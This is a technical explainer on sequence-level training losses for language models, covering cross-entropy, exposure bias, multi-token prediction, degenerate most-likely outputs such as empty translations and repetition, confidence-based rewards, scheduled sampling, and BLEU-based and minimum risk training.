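# Sequence-level training losses for language models

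## What the standard loss computes and what a sequence-level loss changes

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to lower a loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on a given text. Developers first train nearly every large model with a loss that adds up one term for each small unit of text. A sequence-level loss instead scores a complete piece of text, such as an answer or a translation. Developers use one when the property they want, such as correctness or honesty, depends on the whole answer rather than on any single word.

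Tokens are words or parts of words. Most developers build their vocabulary of tokens by byte-pair encoding, which repeatedly replaces the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols with a new symbol. In a toy example from *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026), replacing "ab" with "d" turns the string "abcababc" into "dcddc", and replacing "dc" with "e" then gives "ede". On English text, byte-pair encoding turns an alphabet of around a hundred characters into a vocabulary on the order of ten thousand tokens, in which the most common words are single tokens.

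Most language models in use are autoregressive, meaning that they take the tokens so far and assign a probability to every possible next token. To generate text, software draws a token from that distribution, appends it and runs the model again. The output is the full sequence of tokens generated this way in response to a prompt.

### The token loss already scores the whole text

The standard loss is cross-entropy. For each token of a text in the training data, take the probability the model gave that token in view of the tokens before it, take the logarithm, and add the results up with the sign reversed:

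loss = −[ log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_K | x₁ … x_K₋₁) ]

By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a text is the product of the conditional probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the tokens' conditional log-probabilities add up to the log-probability of the whole text. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) write the training objective both as the sum over tokens and as the log-probability of the whole text, in one equation.

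Suppose the prompt is "Where is the cat?" and the target text, the text from the data that training compares the output with, is "on the mat". The model gives "on" a probability of 0.5, "the" 0.8 after "on", and "mat" 0.25 after "on the". The probability of the whole answer is the product of these, 0.1. Their natural logarithms are −0.69, −0.22 and −1.39, which add up to −2.30, the logarithm of 0.1. The loss is the negative of this number, so it is 2.30 whether we add up the token losses or compute it from the probability of the whole answer. The two calculations agree for every setting of the weights, so they also have the same gradient, the direction in which a small change of the weights increases the loss fastest. Replacing the "token-level" log-likelihood with the "sequence-level" one therefore changes only the name.

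The standard loss rewards resemblance to the data. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues, 2026) restates the standard result that minimising cross-entropy is the same as minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the data's distribution to the model's, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. If a tenth of the texts on some question give a wrong answer, a model that minimises the loss perfectly gives that answer a tenth of the time. The paper also reports tests of sixteen open-weight models on four reasoning benchmarks. In models trained only with the standard loss on general text, the probability of the right answer did not reliably rise as the model grew more certain about an answer. This link was generally stronger in models with further training.

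### Three choices that do change the loss

One choice is whether to compute the loss on text from the training data, as standard training does, or on text the model generates during training. Researchers call these generated samples rollouts.

The summed log-probability of the target text "on the mat" gives no credit to the output "on the rug", even though either phrase would help someone find the cat. A complete output can instead be scored by counting the words it shares with a target text, running it against tests if it is a program, comparing its final number with the correct answer, or asking a judge which of two outputs is better. Such scores can rarely be split into one term per token.

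A log-probability is a smooth function of the weights, so software can differentiate it directly, but software cannot do the same for a judge's verdict on a rollout. The verdict depends on the weights only through the tokens the model sampled, and a tiny change in a weight either leaves those tokens unchanged or produces a different string. The policy gradient instead makes rollouts more or less likely in proportion to their reward, the single number that training assigns to a whole output. Losses on pairs of judged answers also avoid differentiating the verdict, because they use the log-probabilities of answers that already exist.

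A developer can change where the training text comes from without changing how it is scored. In on-policy distillation, a small "student" model writes its own training text and a larger "teacher" model supplies a target for every token, so the scoring is still token by token. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) adapts this method to models with very coarsely rounded weights. A method can also do the reverse and apply a sequence-level score to text the model didn't write.

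### Teacher forcing and exposure bias

In the example, the model predicts "mat" after the true words "on the", even if it would have begun with "under" when generating its own text. Training each prediction on the true preceding text is called teacher forcing, a name that *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) traces to a 1989 paper by Williams and Zipser. Teacher forcing is efficient because the whole text is available from the start, so a transformer, the network design behind most current models, can compute the loss at every position in a single parallel pass.

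In use, the model has no true text to follow, so it continues from whatever it has already written, including its own mistakes, which it never trained on. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. *Generalization in Generation* (2019) notes that people often use "teacher forcing" and "exposure bias" interchangeably, although teacher forcing is at most the cause and exposure bias the symptom.

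The usual worry is that errors compound as the model generates text. Bachmann and Nagarajan calculate that with an error rate of 0.01 per token, the chance of at least one error passes 0.86 by the 200th token. This calculation assumes that only one output is acceptable and that errors are never corrected, which is too strict for most text. They themselves regard compounding errors as a failure of execution, since a model that predicts each token well may still be usable if a wrapper checks its steps and backtracks.

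Researchers have disagreed for years about how much exposure bias harms generation in practice. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* treats text generation as imitation learning, in which an agent copies an expert's moves, and finds that errors accumulate in models trained with teacher forcing. It also argues that perplexity, the standard test metric, does not capture this accumulation. This is plausible because perplexity is calculated from the average token loss, which is also conditioned on true text. *Autoregressive Speech Enhancement via Acoustic Tokens* (2025), however, cites experiments in which exposure bias had little effect on text models, though its own audio model lost considerable quality when it had to run on its own predictions.

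*Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) trained a student model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on text from larger teachers, then compared its next-token predictions on teacher-written contexts with those on contexts it had written itself. The paper interprets the results as evidence that errors build up once the student departs from the teacher's text. The teacher's predictions on the student's text also differed from those on its own text, and the difference grew as the text got longer. This matters for on-policy distillation, which relies on the teacher to correct the student's text. These comparisons measure differences between predictions rather than wrong answers, and the size of the harm in current text models is less certain than its direction. Older remedies, such as scheduled sampling, which mixes the model's own tokens into the training text, have problems of their own.

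Bachmann and Nagarajan raise a different objection to teacher forcing, which is more serious for the choice of a loss. Their test task uses a star-shaped graph with several arms running out from a centre. The prompt lists the edges and names a goal at the tip of one arm, and the target text is the path from the centre to that goal. Because the model is given the true path so far, it can predict nearly every step by finding the edge that starts at the previous node and copying its other end. They call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that read its trainer's cues. Only the first step out of the centre requires knowing which arm leads to the goal. Once the model has learned the shortcut, it predicts the later steps so well that they no longer provide any training signal about the first.

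Transformers and Mamba, an alternative architecture, both failed on new graphs of the same kind, even though the task is trivial when worked backwards from the goal. A perfect next-token predictor would solve every graph and achieve the lowest loss, but training does not reach that solution. The chain-rule identity guarantees that the token loss has the right optimum for matching the data, but not that gradient steps will find it.

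### How later tokens affect earlier positions

A model trained with a next-token loss computes information that helps predict later tokens, but it does not choose a token for its effect on later ones. The forum post *how llms are and are not myopic* lists mixing up these two properties among the most common confusions on the subject.

Take the computation first. In a transformer, each position can read the internal states that the network computed at earlier positions. The loss on a later token therefore sends a gradient back into the earlier work. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, make this exact by treating the weights at each position i as a separate copy θᵢ. With ℓⱼ for the loss at position j, the gradient of the total is

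Σᵢ Σ_{j ≥ i} ∂ℓⱼ / ∂θᵢ

The terms with j greater than i train the network to compute, at position i, information that helps only at later positions. Wu and his co-authors call this pre-caching, and they measured its effect by removing those terms, which they call "myopic" training. On an artificial task that requires computing in advance, ordinary training reached a normalised loss of 0.003 in one setting, while myopic training stalled at 1.03, not far below the 1.26 that a model scores by always answering zero. On ordinary text the difference was small. A GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters reached a cross-entropy of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, compared with 5.33 for a model with no access to earlier positions. At that size, most of the information that later positions used was also needed for predictions at the earlier positions. The gap between ordinary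 and myopic training grew with scale in tests on models of up to 2.8 billion parameters.

Those models are small and old, but newer work supports the mechanism. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) split the gradient at each position exactly into three parts: one from predicting the next token, one from later tokens that read this position, and one that arises elsewhere but changes the same shared weights. They tested a transformer that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. For squares with no bearing on the next move, they could not distinguish the influence of the first part from zero, while the other two parts pushed the network to represent those squares. In a separate toy task, two-layer models could not learn the solution under myopic training. The same internal state is thus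 used both to predict the next token and to store information for later. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) tries to relieve the tension between these uses by giving next-token prediction its own slot. A reply in a 2024 forum dialogue, *goal oriented cognition in a single forward pass*, raises the same tension as an argument against a proposal for joint prediction.

The standard loss scores only the tokens in the target. In the cat example, suppose the model gives "under" a probability of 0.3 as the first word, then "the" 0.8 and "table" 0.9. "Under the table" then has a probability of 0.216, more than twice that of "on the mat", but the loss on the target "on the mat" doesn't include that probability. Training raises the probability of "on" and lowers that of "under" at the first position by amounts that depend only on the probabilities there, regardless of how easy or hard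 the rest of the answer would be after "under".

A comment below the post on myopia explains the reason with a three-part model. An encoder processes x, a first predictor predicts y from the encoding, and a second predictor predicts z from the encoding and the true y. Both losses train the encoder, so if its capacity is limited, it will lose some accuracy on y to improve accuracy on z. Only the loss on y trains the first predictor. Its prediction never reaches the second predictor, so training doesn't push it to pick a y that makes z easier to predict. The post calls this "consequence-blindness", because the training text exists before the model predicts anything and no prediction can change what comes next. The post acknowledges that the argument is weaker when the training data contain text the model wrote. The argument fails for rollouts, because the first token affects everything after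 it, and a reward for the whole output can make that token more or less likely based on those effects.

### Multi-token prediction

One widely used technique sounds like a sequence-level loss and is not one. Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024), in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, trained models to predict the next n tokens at once from each position. A shared network reads the text up to position t, and n separate output heads each predict one of the following tokens:

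loss = − Σₜ Σᵢ₌₁ⁿ log p(xₜ₊ᵢ | x₁ … xₜ)

In multi-token prediction, every term of the loss is still the log-probability of one token from the data. Predicting the n tokens jointly would add nothing, because the chain rule would split the prediction into ordinary next-token terms, and the total would be n times the standard loss, apart from the ends of the text. Multi-token prediction differs only because the head for the third token predicts it without the first two as input. Separate heads also cannot capture how the tokens depend on each other. If half the data continue with "New York" and half with "Los Angeles", the two heads that best fit the data give "New Angeles" a probability of a quarter. *Efficient Joint Prediction of Multiple Future Tokens* (2025) models the later tokens jointly, but it too adds the result to the next-token loss as a weighted extra term.

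In 2024, multi-token prediction improved some results but not others. The 13-billion-parameter multi-token model of Gloeckle and colleagues solved 12% more problems than an equivalent next-token model on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, and 17% more on MBPP, another such set. Small models did worse with the extra prediction heads. On multiple-choice tests with 7-billion-parameter models, two-token prediction made no difference and four-token prediction hurt slightly. On school mathematics, two-token prediction was ahead of next-token prediction after 200 billion training tokens but behind by 500 billion.

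They speculate that the loss puts extra weight on choice points, the tokens that determine what follows. A surprising turn is hard to predict from several positions back, and so are the tokens that depend on it, so the turn affects more of the loss terms. By their count, with n prediction heads, a choice point gets a weight of n(n+1)/2 and an inconsequential token gets n, which is 10 and 4 with four heads. The extra weight trains earlier positions more strongly to prepare for later tokens, but it does not reward the model for choosing one token over another because of where the choice leads.

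Multi-token prediction has since become routine. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (Teoh, 2026) lists DeepSeek-V3 and V4, Nemotron 3, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among the models that use it, and reports that frontier developers still train the extra heads by cross-entropy against the data. Much of the appeal is speed, because the extra heads can draft several tokens ahead and the main next-token head can check the draft in one pass (speculative decoding). According to *AdaMTP* (2026), developers who want only the speed commonly attach the heads to an already trained model and fine-tune the heads.

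Teoh also shows that the gradient for each extra head splits into a term that pulls the head towards the model's own next-token prediction and a noisy remainder. Removing the remainder from the gradient to the heads and the shared network improved next-token prediction at every model size he tried, though his largest model had only 1.2 billion parameters. This removal changes the target for the heads, but the text they train on still comes from the data.

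Later methods extend this idea to text further ahead. *Beyond Multi-Token Prediction* (Mahajan, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) finds that multi-token prediction captures mostly short-range dependencies, and instead trains a head to predict a compact summary of the future text. *Thinking into the Future* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues) lets the network run several internal steps before it outputs a token, and supervises those steps with the true tokens that follow. It reports large gains on mazes and Sudoku. These methods improve how a model learns from existing text, but none of them scores an answer that the model wrote.

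### The order of decisions

A developer who wants to score such answers does best to decide first what number a complete output should get and which useless outputs would get a high one. The form of the score then limits how the gradient can be computed, because a smooth function of the log-probabilities can be differentiated directly and a verdict on a sampled string cannot. The developer next chooses the source of the judgements, which may be a target text, a program, a group of people or another model, each with its own errors. After that, the training run needs checks, because a degenerate solution, a behaviour that does well by the loss but is useless for its purpose, improves the training figures just as real progress would.

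## Why maximising the probability of the model's own text fails

A developer could train a language model to raise the probability it gives to its own complete outputs, without using target texts, tests or judges. This can ruin a working model, because the most probable outputs are often empty or repetitive.

The idea came up in the 2024 dialogue between habryka and dxu, two users of the forum LessWrong. habryka called current language models "1-token reasoners", because standard training never rewards a token for helping later ones. To create a "2-token reasoner", habryka suggested generating all plausible two-token completions and training on the joint loss of the two tokens' log-probabilities. habryka didn't specify what text the loss would compare those completions with, which led to much of the argument in the comments.

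One commenter objected that the model would learn to write whatever made its own next tokens easy to predict. The commenter gave davinci-002, an OpenAI model, the prompt "Once upon a time, there was a". An ordinary 32-token continuation, about a girl born with a special gift, had a summed log-probability of −35.3. The token " a" repeated 32 times had −23.5, which makes it about 130,000 times likelier than the ordinary continuation. The first two repetitions are very improbable, with log-probabilities of −9.32 and −7.77, but by the end the pattern is established and the model gives each further " a" a probability of about 95%. The comparison is informal and covers only one prompt and two outputs. One of the listed log-probabilities, +0.26, must be an error because log-probabilities cannot be positive.

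habryka replied that the ground truth would stay the same, so a model that predicted "aaaaaa" would get the answer wrong. The commenter then separated single outputs from classes of outputs. Suppose there are 10,000 repetitive continuations with an average probability of 10⁻¹⁰ and nearly 10¹⁶ ordinary ones with an average of 10⁻¹⁶. A random draw gives a repetitive continuation about once in a million tries, but a developer who trains the model on its K likeliest outputs will train it almost entirely on repetition. The commenter partly retracted the objection at this point, having read the proposal as one to keep the k most probable outputs, when habryka might have meant sampling them at random or keeping the top k per cent.

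### The likeliest output is often untypical

The mode of a distribution, its single most likely outcome, may almost never occur. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely exact sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, because heads is more likely on every toss. That sequence is about 11 million times more likely than any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails, but its probability is still below 10⁻²². There are so many sequences with exactly 60 heads that together they occur about 8% of the time.

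Text behaves in the same way. There are very many ways to begin a story and only a few ways to repeat one word, so each story gets a tiny share of the probability, and the repetition can be more probable than any one story. As another commenter pointed out to habryka, the chain rule means that sampling each token from the model's distribution is the same as sampling whole texts with the probabilities the model assigns them. Sampling therefore almost always produces an ordinary text, while searching for the most probable text produces the repetition.

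The size of K matters too. With the commenter's numbers, the 10,000 most likely outputs could all be repetitive, although together they hold only a millionth of the probability. Of the million most likely outputs, 99% would be ordinary, as would almost all of the most likely 1% of all outputs. A developer can't generate nearly that many, so in practice a rule that keeps the few most likely outputs selects for repetitive ones.

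### Five objectives on one small example

A small example shows which training objectives favour the mode. Suppose that, for some prompt, the data contain one dull output with probability 0.10 and 90 different ordinary outputs with probability 0.01 each. The dull output is the mode, even though 90% of the data texts are ordinary. Let P be the data's distribution and q the model's. The table gives the values of five objectives, all to be maximised, for a model that copies P, one that always gives the dull output, and one that always gives the same ordinary output.

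| Objective | Formula | Copies the data | Always dull | Always one ordinary output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's log-probability of data texts | Σ P log q | **−4.38** | −∞ | −∞ |
| Model's log-probability of its own samples | Σ q log q | −4.38 | **0** | **0** |
| Data distribution's log-probability of the model's samples | Σ q log P | −4.38 | **−2.30** | −4.61 |
| The same, plus the model's entropy | Σ q log P − Σ q log q | **0** | −2.30 | −4.61 |
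| Chance of an exact match with a random data text | Σ q P | 0.019 | **0.10** | 0.01 |

The log-probability of data texts is the standard loss with its sign reversed. A model that always gives the dull output assigns zero probability to 90% of the data, so its score is negative infinity. The score is highest only when the model matches the data distribution. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, states the stronger result that, up to rescaling, the logarithm is the only score that has this property and depends only on the probability the model gave to the text that occurred.

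The average log-probability a model assigns to its own samples does not involve the data. It equals the negative of the model's entropy, which measures how spread out its outputs are. Any model that always writes the same output therefore reaches the maximum of zero, even if that output is gibberish that never appears in the data.

Another objective scores the model's samples by their probability under the data distribution. Huszár (2015), in *How (Not) to Train Your Generative Model*, uses this as a simple model of how people judge generated text, assuming that a reader familiar with natural text finds improbable text unnatural. This objective penalises gibberish, but a model still maximises it by always producing the single most probable text, which is dull, because any less probable sample lowers the average.

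Adding the model's entropy to the score restores variety. The sum is the negative of the KL divergence from q to P, which is zero only when q equals P. Huszár considers this the ideal objective for generating realistic text. It has the same optimum as the standard loss, but the two lead to different results when a model is too limited to reach that optimum. The standard loss makes such a model spread its probability over everything in the data and over some text that never occurs there. Under Huszár's objective, the model keeps to the biggest cluster of data texts and ignores the smaller ones. Huszár nevertheless rejects the objective as a practical loss because it needs the value of P for every text the model writes, which a finite collection of texts doesn't provide.

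The dull output's share also depends on the weight on the entropy. At half weight, the best q is proportional to the square of P, and the share rises from 10% to 53%. At zero weight, it reaches 100%.

Exact matching, which seems the most natural way to use a target text, favours a model that always writes the dull output. The model writes an output, training draws a text from the data, and the model scores a point if the two are identical. In the data, the dull output has a probability of 0.10 and 90 other texts have a probability of 0.01 each. A model that reproduces this distribution matches with a probability of 0.10² + 90 × 0.01², or 0.019. A model that always writes the dull output matches with a probability of 0.10, about five times as often.

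### What this means for the dialogue

The commenter's first objection is correct for any loss that scores the model's samples by the model's own log-probability. Such a loss doesn't use habryka's ground truth, so it can't penalise the repetition as an error.

habryka's reply is right if the ground truth enters through the model's log-probability of a data text. In that case, though, the proposal is just the standard loss, by the chain rule, and minimising it does not produce a "2-token reasoner".

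In the more interesting reading, the model writes its own text and the loss compares it with the data. If the comparison requires an exact match, the reply fails. A model that always writes the repetition will rarely match the data, but it will still match more often than a model that always writes one particular story. With the commenter's numbers, the repetition matches once in 10¹⁰ tries and the story once in 10¹⁶. The objection still holds here after the retraction, because sampling outputs at random doesn't help if the score then favours the mode.

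habryka had in fact doubted in the dialogue that log-probabilities would work for text the model writes itself, and had suggested a penalty for character-level differences from the true text. This gives partial credit. A string of " a" shares little with any story, so it should do badly, and the winner is whatever output lies closest on average to the texts in the data. That may or may not be a good text, depending on how one measures closeness. habryka later cited a paper on multi-token prediction as basically the same idea, but multi-token prediction scores only tokens from the data.

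### Empty translations

Machine translation gave the clearest evidence that real models have degenerate modes. Developers used to look for a model's most likely translation with beam search, which extends a fixed number of the best partial translations at each step but can miss the most likely one. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) introduced a search that always finds it. Each added token lowers a translation's summed log-probability, so the search can safely abandon a partial translation once its score falls below that of a complete one it has already found.

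An exact search for a model's likeliest German translations of 2,169 English sentences returned an empty translation for 51.8% of them. Exact search scored 2.1 on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that counts word sequences shared with a target text, while beam search with ten partial translations scored 30.3. Beam search missed the likeliest translation for 57.7% of the sentences, which is largely why it worked well. For source sentences of more than 40 tokens, the likeliest translation was almost always empty. With a larger and better model, it was still empty for 25.8% of the sentences.

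Correcting for length helped only partly. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be longer than a quarter of the source sentence, many of the most likely ones were still far too short. Dividing the summed log-probability by the length corrected the lengths. On the subset of sentences they could test, it raised exact search from 27.2 to 36.4 BLEU, still slightly below the 37.0 of ordinary beam search. *Digging Errors in NMT* (2021) gives an example of what keeping the top K translations would do. Among the ten most likely translations of one English sentence, the empty one ranked first and the best one tenth.

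Stahlberg and Byrne blamed the model, but Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, blamed the search for the mode. They trained models to translate between English and German, Sinhala or Nepali in both directions, and drew 1,000 random samples for each sentence. On text like the training data, the samples resembled human translations fairly closely in length and choice of words, while beam search usually gave translations that were too short. The models spread probability over so many translations that even a rarely sampled one can be the mode. For 37% of the English sentences with German translations, all 1,000 samples were different. Between 7% and 29% of sentences, depending on the language pair, had at least one empty translation among their samples, and those sentences had only about 1.2 empty translations per thousand samples.

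However, single random samples scored worse than beam search, averaging 25.9 against 29.4 on METEOR, another measure of overlap with a target text. Eikema and Aziz scored 30.2 by drawing 30 samples and picking the one that most resembled the others. This method avoids picking an empty translation, because it resembles nothing else in the set. They note that looking for the mode amounts to the same procedure with a resemblance measure that counts only exact matches (the last row of the table above).

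Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, showed that even a perfect model can have a degenerate mode. Suppose a scientific paper has 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts, but a small fraction of the training examples contain one of ten bad texts instead. Each good abstract has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. If more than about 8 in 10³⁰ training examples are bad, each bad text is more probable than any good one, and a model that has learned the data perfectly will rank the bad texts first. With only 20 good answers, a third of the data would have to be bad for this to happen, so the problem mostly affects open-ended tasks. Yoshida's later thesis, *Making the Most of your Model* (2024), supports Eikema and Aziz's view that a model should be judged by its whole distribution, but bases this on what causes bad modes rather than on how little probability the mode has.

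The same paper gives a case where the mode, the single most likely output, is better than a sample. Suppose the data consist of good 100-word stories in which each word has a one-in-ten chance of being misspelled. A sample from a model that fits this data will have about ten misspellings, while the mode will have none, because each word is more likely to be spelled correctly than misspelled. So whether more probable text is better depends on the kind of noise in the data.

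Yoshida and colleagues also ran exact search on LLaMA-7B and two versions of it fine-tuned to follow instructions, Alpaca and Guanaco. The most likely output was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts with LLaMA, 16% with Alpaca and 7.7% with Guanaco. When it was not empty, it was often good, though LLaMA's often repeated the prompt. Fine-tuning on complete answers evidently removes many of these empty outputs, but not all. These models date from 2023, and there appear to be no comparable exact searches on today's much larger models.

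The dispute over where the fault lies matters less for training than for translation. A model whose most probable output is an empty answer may still write it only once in a thousand tries, which does little harm. Training the model with a loss that rewards its most probable output makes the empty answer its usual one.

### Repetition in current models

In 2020, Holtzman and colleagues drew wide attention to neural text degeneration, their term for the generic and repetitive text that could come from beam search or from sampling at low temperature, which makes likely tokens even more likely. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) recount in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* that the problem shrank as models grew and training data improved, helped by remedies such as unlikelihood training, which directly lowers the probability of repeated text. They found little looping in several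 models trained to follow instructions.

Repetition reappeared in reasoning models, which write long working before they answer. Pipis and colleagues gave open reasoning models problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a high-school contest, and counted an output as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. When the models always took the most likely next token, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model looped in 76% of its outputs and a 32-billion-parameter one in 37%. Looping became rarer as the temperature rose. These results show that seeking high probability still leads to repetition in models much newer than davinci-002, but they don't directly measure the mode, because always taking the most likely next token does not guarantee the most likely whole output.

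The data alone can't explain these loops. OpenThinker3, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, looped in 30% of its outputs, while the larger model whose text it was trained on looped in 4%. Pipis and colleagues attribute the difference to steps that are hard to learn. Suppose the right next step in a proof has a probability of 0.7 in the data and restating an earlier fact has 0.3, but the small model can't distinguish the right step from four others that would be right in other proofs. The standard loss then trains it to split the 0.7 evenly among the five steps, giving each 0.14. The restatement stays at 0.3, so it becomes the most likely choice. Each repetition also makes the next one more likely, as in the commenter's string of " a".

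### Rewarding a model for its own confidence

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) later tested the proposal in nearly its pure form in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*. They had Qwen2.5 models write solutions to mathematics problems and rewarded each solution for how confident the model was in it, without checking the answer. They tried several measures of confidence.

When the reward was the summed log-probability of the whole solution, the solutions quickly became shorter and less accurate. Every token adds a negative number to the sum, so the easiest way to raise the reward is to write fewer tokens. When the sum was divided by the length, the model could raise the average by adding tokens that were easy to predict, so its solutions became too long and training became unstable. A reward for low entropy at each token made a 1.5-billion-parameter model repeat a single character,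 whatever the prompt, after a few updates.

Self-certainty did better than the other measures. It is the average KL divergence between a uniform distribution over the vocabulary and the model's next-token distributions. Rewarding it raised the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 54.4% to 61.2%, close to the 63.6% it reached with a reward for correct answers. But self-certainty is no more tied to correctness than the other measures are, and a model can increase it without limit by pushing the probabilities of unused tokens towards zero. When Zhao and colleagues differentiated self-certainty directly as a loss, accuracy rose at first and then collapsed. They got better results with a policy gradient, which used the score only to compare solutions to the same problem, together with a KL penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

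The gain probably arises because the model is more often right when it is confident, so favouring its confident answers improves its accuracy for a while. But the reward does not measure correctness, so training can keep raising confidence after the two stop being correlated. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) reports that self-certainty kept rising during training while accuracy on mathematics problems fell to zero, for both Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Zhao and colleagues had reported a modest improvement for the same Llama model, so the result must depend heavily on the details of the run.

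*No Free Lunch* (2025) compares several such rewards and finds that they work better for base models, which have had no instruction training, than for instruction-tuned ones. It attributes the difference to the base models' higher entropy. Concentrating a model's outputs can help when they are still widely spread, but instruction tuning has already done much of this. Rewards for correct answers can also reduce entropy sharply, as *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports, but with those rewards the answer key determines which outputs become more likely.

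### Scheduled sampling

Scheduled sampling, which Bengio and colleagues introduced in 2015 as a remedy for exposure bias, uses the model's own text only as context. It still scores the model on the true next token, but it keeps each true token in the preceding text with probability ε and otherwise replaces it with one sampled from the model. Training begins with ε at 1, which is ordinary teacher forcing, and gradually lowers it to 0.

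Huszár proved that this loss has the wrong optimum. Take texts of two tokens, x₁ and x₂. With unlimited data, scheduled sampling minimises

KL(P(x₁) ‖ Q(x₁)) + ε · E_{z∼P} KL(P(x₂ | z) ‖ Q(x₂ | z)) + (1 − ε) · E_{z∼Q} KL(P(x₂) ‖ Q(x₂ | z))

where P is the data's distribution, Q is the model's, z is the first token that the model sees, and E is an average over z. The term with ε covers the cases where the model sees the true first token, and it teaches the right conditional probabilities. The term with 1 − ε covers the cases where the model sees a token it sampled itself. The second token still comes from the original text, which has nothing to do with the sampled token. The best prediction is then P(x₂), the overall frequency of the second token, whatever the first token was.

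At ε = 0, the optimal model matches the frequency of each token at each position but ignores all connections between tokens. If half the data say "New York" and half say "Los Angeles", this model follows "New" with "York" half the time and with "Angeles" the other half. At ε = 0.5, a model with the right frequencies for the first word would still write "Angeles" after "New" a quarter of the time. Huszár describes the degenerate solution as a network that counts its position in the text and ignores the text's content. Such a model recovers well from its own mistakes, but only because it ignores what it has already written.

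Scheduled sampling nevertheless contributed to the winning entry in a 2015 image-captioning contest. Huszár speculates that the developers stopped training long before the optimum, and that the gain came from a lucky interaction between early stopping and the other settings. His proof assumes unlimited data and a model flexible enough to reach the optimum, so it doesn't rule out gains from a short training run.

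The flaw is pairing the model's text with a target that belongs to a different text. On-policy distillation avoids this because the teacher predicts the next token from the student's text.

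## Scoring a whole output against a target text or a rule

A useful score for whole outputs has to give partial credit, because an exact match with a target text is rare and favours the most probable output. Developers have given credit for sharing words with a target text or having a similar meaning, for obeying a rule, and for reasoning that makes a known answer more probable. Each of these scores can be high for an output that is wrong or useless.

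### Counting shared words

BLEU starts from the proportion of the output's n-word sequences that also occur in the target text, for n from 1 to 4. It takes the geometric mean of the four proportions and lowers the score if the output is shorter than the target:

BLEU = min(1, e^(1 − r/c)) × (p₁ p₂ p₃ p₄)^¼

where pₙ is the proportion for n-word sequences, c is the length of the output and r the length of the target. ROUGE, a family of scores for summaries, puts more weight on how much of the target the output covers. In its simplest form, ROUGE-2 is the proportion of the target's word pairs that appear in the output. Both scores need only a target text for each prompt. A single sentence often shares no four-word sequence with its target, which makes the whole BLEU product zero, so developers who train on BLEU usually add one to the counts for n above 1.

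Suppose the target is "the minister did not approve the plan last week". With this smoothing, the output "the minister did approve the plan last week" scores 66 out of 100, although it means the opposite. "Last week the minister rejected the plan" has nearly the right meaning and scores 27.

Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, used such scores as the reward. Their loss is the negative of the expected reward,

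loss = − Σ p(u) · r(u)

where the sum runs over every possible output u. They estimated it from one rollout at a time and updated the weights with the policy gradient. Training from random weights never worked, because a model that picks at random from about 10,000 words almost never writes anything that earns a reward.

MIXER starts with a model that has already had ordinary training. It keeps the standard loss on all but the last two or three words of each text. The model writes those words itself and is trained on them with a loss based on a reward for the result. After a few passes through the data, the model writes another two or three words itself, and this continues until it writes the whole output. Mixing the two losses without this gradual schedule failed.

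MIXER raised ROUGE-2 on headline writing from 13.0 to 16.2, BLEU on German–English translation from 17.7 to 20.7, and BLEU on image captions from 27.8 to 29.2. Scheduled sampling reached 20.1 BLEU on translation, close to MIXER's score, but lowered the headline score to 12.2. The networks were tiny by current standards, with a few hundred units per layer.

Training a headline-generation model on one metric can lower its score on another. A model trained on ROUGE-2 scored 5.8 on BLEU, compared with 8.2 for a model with ordinary training and 9.3 for one trained on BLEU. Ranzato and colleagues computed ROUGE-2 without a penalty for superfluous words, which may explain the drop.

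### Minimum risk training

Minimum risk training, which Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, brought to neural translation, averages a cost over a set of candidate outputs:

risk = Σ Q(u) · cost(u), with Q(u) = p(u)^α / Σ p(v)^α

Both sums run over the candidates only. The cost is typically 1 minus smoothed BLEU, and α controls how much more weight the likelier candidates get.

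This example uses the earlier target "on the mat", with α set to 1 and the cost defined as the proportion of words that differ from the target. The table shows the probability the model gives each of the three candidates.

| Candidate | Probability | Q | Cost | Q × cost | Q × (cost − risk) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| on the mat | 0.100 | 0.219 | 0 | 0 | −0.092 |
| on the rug | 0.140 | 0.307 | 0.333 | 0.102 | −0.026 |
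| under the table | 0.216 | 0.474 | 0.667 | 0.316 | +0.118 |

The risk is the sum of the fifth column, 0.418. The last column gives the rate at which the risk changes as a candidate's log-probability rises. To lower the risk, training raises the probability of "on the mat" and, by less, "on the rug", and lowers that of "under the table". The probability of "on the rug" rises because its cost, 0.333, is below the current average cost, which is the risk. Once the risk falls below 0.333, training starts to lower the probability of "on the rug" too. The risk reaches its minimum when "on the mat" has all the probability.

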